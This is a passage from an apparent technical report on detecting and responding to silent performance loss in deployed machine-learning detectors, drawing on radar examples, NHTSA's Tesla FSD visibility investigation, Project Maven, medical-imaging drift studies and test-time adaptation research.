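Covert tests avoid the problems of insertion, but they are expensive and can leak. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the auditors of the US Congress, says that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran about 6,500 a year. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* recounts that screeners at 40 airports did worse when outside contractors ran these tests than when local staff did, probably because they had recognised the local testers. In 2015, other government auditors got weapons and fake explosives past TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Similarly,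 a learned detector can do better on a test boat than on unfamiliar boats if its training data included recordings of the test boat, as the sonar experiments with familiar ships showed.

### Ships and aircraft that identify themselves

Most large ships carry AIS, and many aircraft have similar transponders. Operators can use the reported positions as labels:

1. Work out from the reports where each ship was when the radar scanned that spot.
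2. Look for a detection close to this position.
3. Count a hit if there is one and a miss if there isn't.

Matching radar detections to ships' reported positions needs care. A ship at 20 knots covers about 10 metres a second, so a 30-second-old report puts it about 300 metres from its true position. Operators can reduce this error by interpolating between reports. They should also count each passage as roughly one test, even if the radar scans the ship hundreds of times.

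A busy harbour can supply 69 passages within days, at almost no cost. But the count omits vessels that switch off their transponders and small boats that never had one. If the detection probability stayed at 0.95 for ships with transponders but fell from 0.8 to 0.3 for boats without them, the AIS check would still give 0.95. Operators could measure detection separately for the smallest vessels that do broadcast, since these are probably the most similar to those that don't.

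Transponder reports are also a poor measure of false alarms. A detection with no matching report may be a wave or a vessel that isn't reporting its position, which is the kind of vessel the radar is meant to find.

### A second sensor of another kind

A camera or a second radar can detect vessels that broadcast nothing. Operators take the targets that the camera has found and count how many of them the radar reported as well. This gives the radar's detection probability if the two sensors miss targets independently of each other. In practice both tend to miss small boats, and the estimate is then too high. In this example the sensors are independent for boats of the same size:

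| | Boats | Found by camera | Found by radar | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 40 | 45 | 36 |
| Small | 50 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 70 | 41 |

The radar found 70% of all boats, but 82% (41 of 50) of the boats that the camera found. If operators can tell the sizes apart, they can calculate the radar's detection rate for each size separately and get the right answers, 90% and 50%. The camera's false alarms cause the opposite error, because each one that the radar correctly does not report looks like a miss.

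The comparison also requires both sensors to be working. In fog the camera detects nothing, so it provides no labels for the radar. A manufacturer that removes one sensor, as Tesla did with the radar in its cars, can no longer make the comparison.

### Reviewing alerts and non-alerts

Experts can also label a sample of the system's own data. They often start with the alerts, which are few and need attention anyway. Checking all of a day's alerts shows how many are false, and dividing that number by the day's total observations, nearly all of which are empty, gives the false-alarm probability. Reviewing alerts cannot measure the detection probability, because missed targets don't produce alerts.

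To find misses, the experts have to label a random sample of the observations that the detector classified as empty. A small sample is enough when misses are common. Label-free estimates can't distinguish world A, where 0.2% of the non-alerts contain targets, from world B, where 6% do. But if a patrol visits 100 randomly chosen non-alerts, it will find about six targets in world B and usually none in world A.

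The same method takes far more work when targets are rare. With 10 targets among a million observations, a fall in detection probability from 0.9 to 0.5 raises misses from 1 to 5 per million. To detect this drop with the same error rates as before, experts would have to review about 1.1 million non-alerts and raise an alarm at the fourth missed target. At ten seconds per non-alert, the review would take about 3,000 hours.

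Reviewers can save effort by checking more of the observations that scored just below the alert threshold, then weighting each miss they find by one divided by its chance of being selected. For example, out of a million non-alerts, they might check the 1,000 with the highest scores and a random 1,000 of the other 999,000. A miss in the first group counts once, and a miss in the second counts 999 times. This works well if missed targets tend to score fairly high. If there are five misses and none is in the top 1,000, the random sample has only a 0.5% chance of including any of them.

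All of these checks depend on the expert being able to recognise a target. For radar echoes, the expert often needs a camera image or a patrol report as well.

### An alarm that operators can check after every label

The test with 69 targets is valid only if operators calculate the result once. If they repeat the calculation after every new label, the chance of a false alarm rises well above 5%, as it does when tests for shift are run daily. The betting method described earlier also solves this problem for labels.

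Suppose a healthy detector misses 10% of known targets. A gambler starts with 1 unit, doubles the money at each miss and loses a ninth of it at each hit. While the detector stays healthy, each target multiplies the money by 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1 on average, so the game is fair and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the detection probability has dropped from 0.9 to 0.8, the money reaches 20 after a little over 70 known targets on average, about as many as the one-time test needs. If it has dropped to 0.5, this takes about a dozen targets on average.

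This simple game requires knowing the old miss rate exactly. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a more general procedure:

1. From old labelled data, calculate an upper limit for the old average loss.
2. After each new label, calculate a lower limit for the average loss since monitoring began. These limits are wide enough to hold at all times together.
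3. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerated increase.

If the limits in steps 1 and 2 each have at most a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any distribution shift, including a gradual one, as long as the observations are independent and the loss has a fixed range, such as 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss. Labels can arrive late or in batches.

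To keep its guarantee against false alarms, the method ignores some real increases in error. In one simulation with 1,000 old examples, the upper limit was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, and Podkopaev and Ramdas tolerated an increase of 5 points. With these settings, an increase of 6 points would typically never raise an alarm, even with unlimited labels.

They also tested the procedure on a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of several distortions, only moving the digits sideways or up and down consistently raised an alarm. This distortion hurt the network most, but it is arguably the least harmful to a human eye, so a person inspecting the images would probably have worried about a different one.

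To avoid the running average's slow response after a long good period, operators can start a new test at every observation and raise an alarm when any test does. This gives a weaker guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ observations, where δ is each test's false-alarm probability. With one known target a day, δ = 0.001 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days. In the betting example, the money must then reach 1,000 instead of 20, which takes about 160 known targets at a detection probability of 0.8.

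### Getting more from a few labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adapts this procedure for cases where labels are scarce but unlabelled data are plentiful. A second model guesses the missing labels, and the few true labels correct for its mistakes:

estimated error = (average predicted error on unlabelled data) + (average of true error − predicted error on labelled data)

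Suppose the detector disagrees with the second model on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled observations. On 100 labelled observations, it disagrees 10 times but is wrong 15 times. Treating the second model's guesses as correct therefore understates the error rate by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 5% = 17%.

Both groups must be random samples from the same conditions. The second model's mistakes then cancel out on average, so the limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate that model is. Methods that use no new labels, such as *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, need assumptions about the deployed model that are hard to verify.

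A good second model makes the estimate more precise. If the errors it predicts correlate at 0.7 with the true errors, and there are 15 unlabelled observations for each labelled one, the variance falls to about 54% of what the labels alone would give, so a little over half as many labels give the same precision. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls only to about 92%. The method therefore uses past data to adjust the weight it gives the predictions, and lowers it when they turn out to be uninformative.

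The savings in the experiments were smaller. Each step provided one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases, so the number of steps equals the number of labels.

| Task | Average error passes the tolerated level | Alarm with labels alone | Alarm with predictions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | step 600 | about 800 | about 760 |
| Questions to a language model | step 280 | about 530 | about 500 |

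That is 30 to 40 fewer labels, a reduction of about 5%. With the strongest second model, the alarm in the language task came at about step 450. A method without new labels raised no alarm in the photograph task during the experiment. When the second model was poor, the method with an adjustable weight was about as fast as using labels alone, while a fixed weight could make it slower. These experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would delay all the alarms.

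The experiment closest to sensing used a simulated radio receiver. Transmitters already send known symbols, called pilots, among the real data, and the experiment used one extra pilot per block as the labelled case. As before, adding predictions led to an earlier alarm on average. The paper includes no tests on radar or sonar.

A coastal radar has no such supply of known signals mixed in with the real ones. If 10 in a million observations contain a target, labeling one random observation per step will turn up a target about once in 100,000 steps. The correction is then based almost entirely on empty observations, so it can't show that the detector and the second model are missing the same boats.

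## What has happened when systems in use met changed conditions?

Tesla's driver-assistance program, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watch. It relies on cameras alone. Glare, fog and dust can spoil camera images, so the car also runs a degradation detection system meant to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. Since October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has been investigating crashes in such conditions. The investigation isn't finished, but its documents describe in unusual detail how such a system can fail on the road.

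### From four crashes to nine

When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it developed the degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged was in a fatal crash. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the system the next day.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 to assess whether the Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in about 2.4 million vehicles reacted appropriately to reduced visibility. The agency had found four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) states that one of these crashes killed a pedestrian and another involved a reported injury.

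On 18 March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death, and the number of vehicles under investigation had grown to an estimated 3,203,754. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this stage, also lists six more incidents for analysis. The alleged defect is now limited to a failure of the degradation detection system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately", which is close to this report's meaning of silent degradation.

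An investigation tests whether an alleged defect exists. NHTSA reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency concludes only that the data "raise concerns", but Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports as a finding that the system fails to warn drivers.

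The caution is justified because crashes are a biased sample of the system's performance. Suppose cars meet fog or glare 10,000 times and the system warns in time in 90% of cases. If 1% of the encounters without a timely warning and 0.01% of the encounters with a timely warning end in a crash, there will be about ten crashes without a timely warning and one with it. An investigator who sees only these eleven crashes will find that the system failed to warn in time in ten of them, even though it warned in time in 90% of all encounters. The nine crashes are good evidence that the system can miss ordinary glare and fog, but they don't show how often it does.

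### Tesla's position

According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis indicated that the updated degradation detection system "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, and the wording implies that it would have made no difference in the other six. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

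In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described another approach to glare, a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation glare causes. As NHTSA describes it, the claim covers glare but not fog or dust, which block light before it reaches the camera.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the decision to drop radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a public post in which he wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but argued that no such radar existed at the time and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with ordinary radar. The Electrek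 journalist replied that such radars already existed, and says that Musk did not respond to this point.

Musk could be right about the total number of errors while NHTSA is right to worry about fog. Suppose radar causes one extra error in every 1,000 hours of clear driving but prevents one in every 10 hours of fog or glare. If fog and glare make up less than about 1% of driving, removing the radar reduces the total. The remaining errors occur mostly in poor visibility, where the driver depends on a warning that the car derives from the same impaired cameras. These rates are invented, and neither Musk's statements nor the agency's papers include real ones.

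### What the agency asked for in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One asks for messages, test records and technical reports related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had already handed over. NHTSA writes that the document appears particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. Electrek believes the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss, but bases this only on the title.

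Other requests show what an outsider needs to know in order to judge a monitor. For two functions called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, NHTSA asks for:

- the size of the training, validation and test data, and how many examples show fog, glare or airborne dust
- the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences
- the threshold, and the dates and reasons for any change to it

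NHTSA's questions about training data suggest these functions are learned detectors too. If so, they can fail on glare of a kind missing from their training data, just as the driving software can. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

A car that brakes or sounds a warning in harmless haze annoys its driver, so its maker has a reason to raise the monitor's threshold, even if that causes more misses. NHTSA asks Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 that was intended to reduce false detections and needless braking in reduced visibility, and to say whether any of them increased misses.

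A correct detection also doesn't help the driver if the warning comes too late. At 65 miles an hour a car covers about 29 metres a second, so an alert two seconds before impact leaves the driver about 58 metres to understand it and brake. NHTSA therefore wants to know separately how long after fog or glare comes into view FSD detects it, alerts the driver and hands over control.

A 2024 update made the alert less conspicuous by changing the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removing its chime. The agency asks Tesla to explain these changes and provide any study of how they affected drivers. It also asks Tesla to comment on 15 public statements, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which gives drivers who believe it less reason to take over when visibility worsens.

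Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include those on "Radar Saves Us", the photon-counting update, the details of each crash and the changes to reduce false detections. Tesla said it needed more time to locate and compile the material. The answers about the failsafe functions' error counts and the missing chime were still due on 12 August.

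Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the case as an engineering analysis in October 2026. Electrek reports that the agency typically completes this stage within 18 months, which in this case would be by September 2027, and then either closes the case or seeks a recall.

### Crashes that the count may leave out

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. There may therefore have been more than nine such crashes, but nobody outside Tesla can say how many more.

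US manufacturers must report certain crashes involving driver assistance under the Standing General Order. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes through such reports or the media, and of the other two through Tesla's answers. None came from a complaint to the agency, whose *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) is an empty list. This is to be expected if the failure is silent, because a driver whose car passes through a dust cloud without detecting it or hitting anything has nothing to report.

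Tesla has also reported crashes late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, refers to numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. When it opened the audit, NHTSA (2025) wrote that Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault. The audit is meant to check whether any reports are still missing.

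The number of crashes counted also depends on how recently FSD must have been active before the impact. In June 2026 senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised Tesla's public safety statistics in a letter to the agency (Senator Markey's office, 2026). According to the letter, Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was active within the last five seconds, while the Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. The visibility investigation uses 15 seconds. If a driver takes over ten seconds before a crash because the car has failed to slow down in fog, the regulator counts the crash but Tesla's statistics leave it out.

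The senators also argue that Tesla can miss data on the most serious crashes, because an impact may destroy the equipment that transmits it. They are critics of the company, and their letter is not an official finding. But they partly rely on Tesla's own safety report, which they cite as saying that poor reception and damage to the car's communication systems can affect which events are recorded.

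The cause of a crash can remain uncertain even after the crash is reported. Digital Trends reports that a Tesla drove through a closed section of a California freeway on 13 October 2026, past cones and flares, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he was asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility played any part. The car's data logs could show what the software was doing.

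Much of the evidence in the main investigation is not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's answers secret "in perpetuity", including its own analysis of how effective FSD is. It argues that competitors could use the material to improve their technology and that hostile people could use it to smear the brand. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) makes the same request for data on eight reported incidents. In 2025 Tesla requested confidentiality for every page of one answer, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The error counts that NHTSA requested in July could settle how well the monitor works, but the public may never see them.

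### Project Maven in snow

Military users publish even less. Project Maven is a US Defense Department program that uses machine learning to find vehicles and other objects in images from drones and satellites. Katrina Manson reported in the Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's rate fell below 30%.

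If these figures are detection probabilities, Maven missed about 40 of every 100 tanks in ordinary conditions and more than 70 in snow. The loss is plausible because snow changes the background and can cover part of the vehicle, and Shaya's radar networks lost even more when the scene changed. But the article is a press account that doesn't give the number of images, the false-alarm rate or the amount of snow in the training data, and the 60% may be an average over very different sensors and places.

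The figures also don't show whether the degradation was silent. Someone must have compared Maven's output with correct answers to obtain them, and a unit that knows about the problem can rely on its analysts when it snows. A unit that had seen only the 60% average would not know to do so. The Defense Department does not appear to have published later accuracy figures by weather, so an outsider cannot tell whether retraining has closed the gap. The Air Force test described earlier is even less well documented, since the only record is a general's remarks.

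### Mammograms before and after a software upgrade

Medical imaging is much better documented. Hospitals keep their images, and biopsies or later scans eventually supply many of the correct answers. Researchers can therefore run a program on several years of old images and see how well it would have done.

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a commercial program that flags women for further tests. The program was run on three years of mammograms from 55,916 women in a regional UK screening programme. At the threshold chosen in advance, it would have flagged 48.3% of the women, while the screening service had called back 5.0%. With a new threshold chosen on local data, the program would have flagged 13.0%.

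During those three years the clinics upgraded the software on their mammography machines. After the upgrade, the share of women the program flagged roughly tripled, although the program had not changed. De Vries and colleagues had to set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. With these thresholds, the program would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found by screening (91.4%) and 47 of 138 cancers found between screening rounds (34.1%).

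At a clinic that screens 100 women a day, staff would notice almost at once if the number flagged tripled from 10 to 30. An upgrade that lowered the scores for cancers alone would be far more dangerous. Cancers are so rare that the number of women flagged would barely fall, as with the alerts in the surveillance example, so staff would need follow-up results to discover that the system was missing cancers.

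The study was retrospective, so none of these flags affected a patient. It followed only one program in one region. But the evaluation of Google's system in the British health service also found that the threshold needed resetting at new sites, so the problem isn't limited to one product.

### Chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the pandemic, a large shift with a known date, to compare three ways of monitoring chest X-rays. One compares compressed versions of the images, another compares a classifier's outputs, and the third combines the two. The study also tracked the classifier's performance against labels.

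The classifier's performance stayed roughly the same when COVID-19 patients began to appear, so monitoring performance alone would not have revealed the new disease. Monitoring that included the classifier's outputs detected the change. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift, and that whether a monitor detects drift depends heavily on the number of images and on the patients.

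This result has two possible readings. If the classifier was as accurate as before on the findings it was built to recognise, the alarm was about a harmless shift. The alarm could also have been warranted, because a classifier with a fixed list of findings has no class for a disease that did not exist when it was trained. Its score on the old list can stay constant while it fails to identify the illness that doctors most want to know about. A radar classifier would have the same problem with a new type of boat, even if its accuracy on the old types remained perfect.

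### Why these cases do not add up to a rate

These cases became known in different ways, and each way favors certain kinds of failure. Crashes led to the Tesla investigation, and crash records contain failures that did visible damage. A journalist and a general disclosed the military figures, and press reports tend to contain striking failures. Researchers went looking for the changes in medical images, and they study shifts that they can date and label. A coastal radar that gradually stops detecting the faintest boats would not appear in any of these records.

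Field evidence can still show that a kind of failure occurs, and sometimes how. It can also refute a claim that a system works in all conditions. It can't give a failure rate unless we know how many failures went unrecorded. The table shows two invented fleets of cars with the same nine known crashes.

| | Monitor usually works | Monitor often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with poor visibility | 100,000 | 100,000 |
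| Encounters without a timely warning | 1,000 (1%) | 30,000 (30%) |
| Share of these that end in a crash | 1% | 0.1% |
| Crashes | 10 | 30 |
| Share of crashes that the regulator learns of | 90% | 30% |
| **Known crashes** | **9** | **9** |

The monitor in the second fleet fails 30 times as often. Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles wouldn't help, because the 3.2 million includes every car that has ever had FSD active, even if it has hardly driven in fog. The senators point out in their letter that NHTSA does not adjust the reported crash numbers for distance driven. In July the agency asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow a crash rate per mile, but it did not ask how many of those miles were in fog, glare or dust.

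The count of known crashes can also rise when the actual number of crashes has not changed. If the second fleet's manufacturer repaired its data collection so that the regulator learned of 90% of crashes instead of 30%, the count would rise from 9 to 27.

We don't know how often the monitor gave no warning during uneventful encounters. An investigator could estimate this from a random sample of ordinary drives by having people check the video for glare, fog and dust. The mammography study had similar data because it included women without cancer as well as women with it. For military detectors, most of the ordinary recordings and known misses are secret, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

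## What can be done once degradation is suspected, and what do rules require?

Moving the threshold is the quickest response to a suspected loss, because it changes one number and doesn't alter the network. Whether it helps depends on which scores have changed. Suppose the scores of empty observations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and target scores follow the same curve shifted to mean 5. A threshold of 3.72 then gives 100 false alarms per million observations and a detection probability of 0.90. The table shows the effect of resetting the threshold to restore that false-alarm rate after the scores change.

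| What changed | False alarms per million, old threshold | Detection probability, old threshold | Detection probability after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores fall by 1 | about 1 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Scores of empty observations rise by 1 | about 3,300 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Scores of targets fall by 1.28 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The reset needs no labels because, when targets are rare, the 100th highest score in a million recent observations is close to the right threshold. The reset fully repairs the damage if all scores have moved together, as they might when a receiver loses gain. It does nothing in the last row, where the false-alarm rate had not changed. To restore detection to 0.90 there, operators would have to lower the threshold to 2.44 and accept about 7,400 false alarms per million. They would also need some other reason to think the detector was missing targets.

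### Falling back to something simpler

Engineers can also take the network out of the decision. Ferreira and colleagues describe the neural simplex architecture, which switches from a learned controller to a simpler, safer one when it detects unsafe behaviour. They consider this hard to apply to camera-based systems because often no simple program can do the same job. The approach suits radar better, since a CFAR detector needs no training and can process the same echoes.

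But the simpler detector also has to perform better than the network in the current conditions. In the spiky sea clutter described earlier, a classical detector limited to one false alarm per million found about 55% of fairly strong targets. If the network's detection probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7 in that sea, switching would lower it further, to about 0.55. Operators could instead report whatever either detector finds. A network that finds 50% of targets and a classical detector that finds 55% would together find about 78% if they missed targets independently. The real gain would probably be smaller because both tend to miss faint targets, and operators would get the false alarms of both.

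A restricted mode keeps the network but relies on it for less. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a system uncertain whether an object is a car or a truck could report "vehicle". A sonar could likewise report "ship" instead of "tanker". This helps when the network confuses one type of ship with another, but not when it confidently scores a ship as background noise.

Other remedies depend on the cause. A backup sensor can replace a broken one, and software can remove haze from an image. According to Ferreira and colleagues, neither helps when the objects being detected have changed, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer is used on people in winter clothes. They also point out that emergency braking, a common last resort, may be unsafe on a motorway. Similarly, switching off a coastal radar leaves the coast unwatched.

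### Handing over to a person

Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing control back to a human driver can be hazardous when the driver must react quickly. A coastal radar crew usually has more time, because a boat at 20 knots takes about five minutes to cover 3 kilometres.

The crew has too much data to review by hand. At ten seconds per observation, reviewing a million observations a day would take about 350 people working eight-hour shifts. One person can review about 2,900 per shift. If the system selects those 2,900 by score, the person sees only what the suspect detector ranks highest and misses any target with a very low score. To take over fully, the crew therefore needs another way to search, such as a camera or a patrol.

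People miss targets too, as the airport screeners and the Army analysts compared with Project Maven did. But both groups were already looking for targets, while an operator who has spent months confirming a machine's alerts must first notice that something is wrong. Neither result therefore shows how well a handover to the operator would work.

### Retraining on the system's own records

Retraining can teach a network the new conditions if the new examples include what it has been missing. Ferreira and colleagues describe a common industrial practice of storing large amounts of data during operation and labelling it later. People usually assign the labels by hand, but other sensors or models can also supply them. Adding new types can cause a network to forget old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, so developers also have to retest the network on the old types.

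Stored labels are biased if they come only from alerts. Suppose 100 boats of a familiar type and 100 of a new type pass a radar, and the detector finds 90 of the first and 20 of the second. Crews confirm these 110 alerts, and the developers label everything else "no target". Of the 100 echoes from the new type, 80 carry the wrong label. If all 100 look alike and nothing else resembles them, a network trained well on these labels learns to give them a target probability of 20%. With a threshold of 50%, it misses every boat of the new type. The next set of records contains no confirmed boats of that type, so further retraining reinforces the error.

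Developers can leave unconfirmed observations out of the training data, which avoids the wrong labels. But boats of the new type then make up only 18% of the target examples instead of half, and the 20 that the detector found are probably those with the strongest echoes.

A test on the same records would not reveal the loss, because they contain only targets that the old detector reported. Developers also need targets from outside the alerts, such as boats that a second sensor found or missed targets found by reviewing a random sample of non-alerts.

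Zang and colleagues warn that retraining a radar detector unnecessarily can also build up errors from poor samples and from pseudo-labels, which are the network's own outputs treated as correct labels. They recommend updating the detector only after finding a substantial loss of performance. This is sensible, but it requires a reliable measurement of the loss.

### Letting the network adapt itself

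Test-time adaptation skips the labels altogether. The network keeps adjusting its parameters while in use, with nothing but the incoming data to guide it. *Tent* (2020) introduced a widely used version, which adjusts the network so that its answers become more certain. It measures uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. With two classes and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06. The procedure is:

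1. Take a batch of new observations and run it through the network.
2. Normalise the network's internal features with their average and spread in this batch, instead of the values from training.
3. Calculate the average entropy of the answers.
4. Slightly adjust a scale and an offset for each feature in the direction that lowers the entropy.
5. Continue from the adjusted network with the next batch.

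Step 2 resembles what CFAR does with the background level. If every feature doubles because the sensor has become more sensitive, the normalised features stay the same.

Steps 3 and 4 assume that each class forms a cluster, with few observations in between. A network is least certain near the boundary between two classes. If a shift has pushed a cluster across that boundary, making the network more certain can move the boundary back into the gap between clusters. When the clusters overlap, as those of faint boats and waves do, there is no gap for the boundary to move into.

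The mathematics also shows the danger. With two classes, let z be the raw score, positive when the network favours "target", and p the target probability. The slope of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

The adjustment lowers the entropy by raising z when z is positive and lowering it when z is negative. This strengthens whatever answer the network already gives, right or wrong. If the network gives a real boat a target probability of 0.3, the boat's contribution to the adjustment pushes that probability towards zero.

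### Gains and collapse

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested how long the gains last. They fed networks streams of 7.5 million photographs with slowly changing distortions, such as one kind of noise fading into another. They kept the difficulty of each stream constant so that any fall in accuracy would come from the adaptation. The table shows average accuracy for a standard network, ResNet-50, at three levels of difficulty.

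| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Normalisation only (step 2) | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA, which selects and weights the images it learns from | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| RDumb, similar to ETA but reset every 1,000 batches | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Normalisation alone helped throughout, but Tent eventually performed far worse than no adaptation, a failure Press and colleagues call collapse. Returning the network to its original parameters at regular intervals prevented collapse and gave the best accuracy of the methods they tried. One other method, EATA, also avoided collapse with this network, but with a different type of network it scored 38.5% on the medium streams, below the 42.0% without adaptation.

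ETA's collapse did not show up on an older benchmark a tenth as long, where the method scored 43.8%, compared with 18.0% without adaptation. A radar that handles a million observations a day would process as many as the longer benchmark contains in about eight days.

A more recent study, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), found no collapse in Tent or two other methods over 256 batches of small distorted photographs. This is weak evidence about long use, because the streams in *RDumb* ran to about 117,000 batches. The 2026 study also found that Tent did slightly more harm than normalisation alone on a few mild distortions, where the original network was already accurate.

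Tests on sound recordings are closer to passive sonar. In *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Denton and colleagues (2023) started with a network trained on recordings of individual birds. They adapted it to recordings from microphones left outdoors, where the birds were fainter, sang at the same time and were mixed with the noise of wind and rain. All but one of the existing methods failed to improve the network consistently, and some made it worse. The exception had to be stopped at the right moment, which requires labels from the new conditions. Their own method, which encourages similar answers for recordings with similar features, was more stable.

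### How adaptation hides its own failure

A network can satisfy the entropy objective without getting better at its task. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) explains that entropy is also lowest when the network confidently gives the same answer to every input. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes another shortcut, inflating all the raw scores, which raises confidence without changing any answer. The paper finds that the risk of collapse is greater for weaker networks and in harder conditions, where help is most needed.

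The first shortcut is especially easy to take when targets are rare. Suppose 99% of observations are empty with a raw score of −2, 1% are targets with a raw score of 1, and adaptation can change only one offset added to all scores. Because most observations are empty, adaptation lowers the offset. Once the offset has fallen by 1.5, the targets score −0.5, and the detector misses all of them instead of finding them all as before. Its average confidence has risen from 88% to 97%, so an operator who watches for falling confidence would conclude that the detector had improved.

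Collapsed networks make predictions with extreme certainty, and so with very low entropy. The method in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) therefore resets the network when the average entropy of its predictions falls below a small limit. In surveillance, nearly every observation may be obviously empty, so a healthy detector's average entropy could already be close to that limit.

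In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) recalibrate the alarm as the network changes. After each update, they run 1,000 stored labelled examples through the adapted network and find the uncertainty limit that best separates its wrong answers from its right ones. They then take the share of new answers above the limit and subtract the share of stored examples on which the original network was uncertain but right. If these shares are 40% and 10%, they infer an error rate of at least about 30%. This assumes that uncertain but correct answers have not become much more common, and checking that requires new labels.

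In their main example, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs. A simpler alarm, which used the network's uncertainty directly in place of its error rate, missed the loss of performance in three of four cases. The recalibrated alarm detected it somewhat later than an alarm with access to the true labels. In a separate test, the researchers made Tent collapse until it put every image in the same class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. They caution that such delays may be too long where late detection has serious consequences.

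This alarm tracks the overall error rate, and most tests set its tolerance at 5 percentage points. If 10 in a million observations contain a target, a collapse to "no target" adds at most 0.001 points, so the alarm would not go off. Developers could instead run stored target examples through the network after every update and reset it if it starts to miss them. That would catch the collapse in the offset example, but not a failure to detect new kinds of target. *EviATTA* (2026), a study of medical images, argues for adding a little expert guidance during adaptation, because a network's own signals become unreliable when the data shift.

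### What the rules ask for

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), describes how far practice is from settled standards. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It concentrates on generative AI but states that its concepts also apply to other machine learning.

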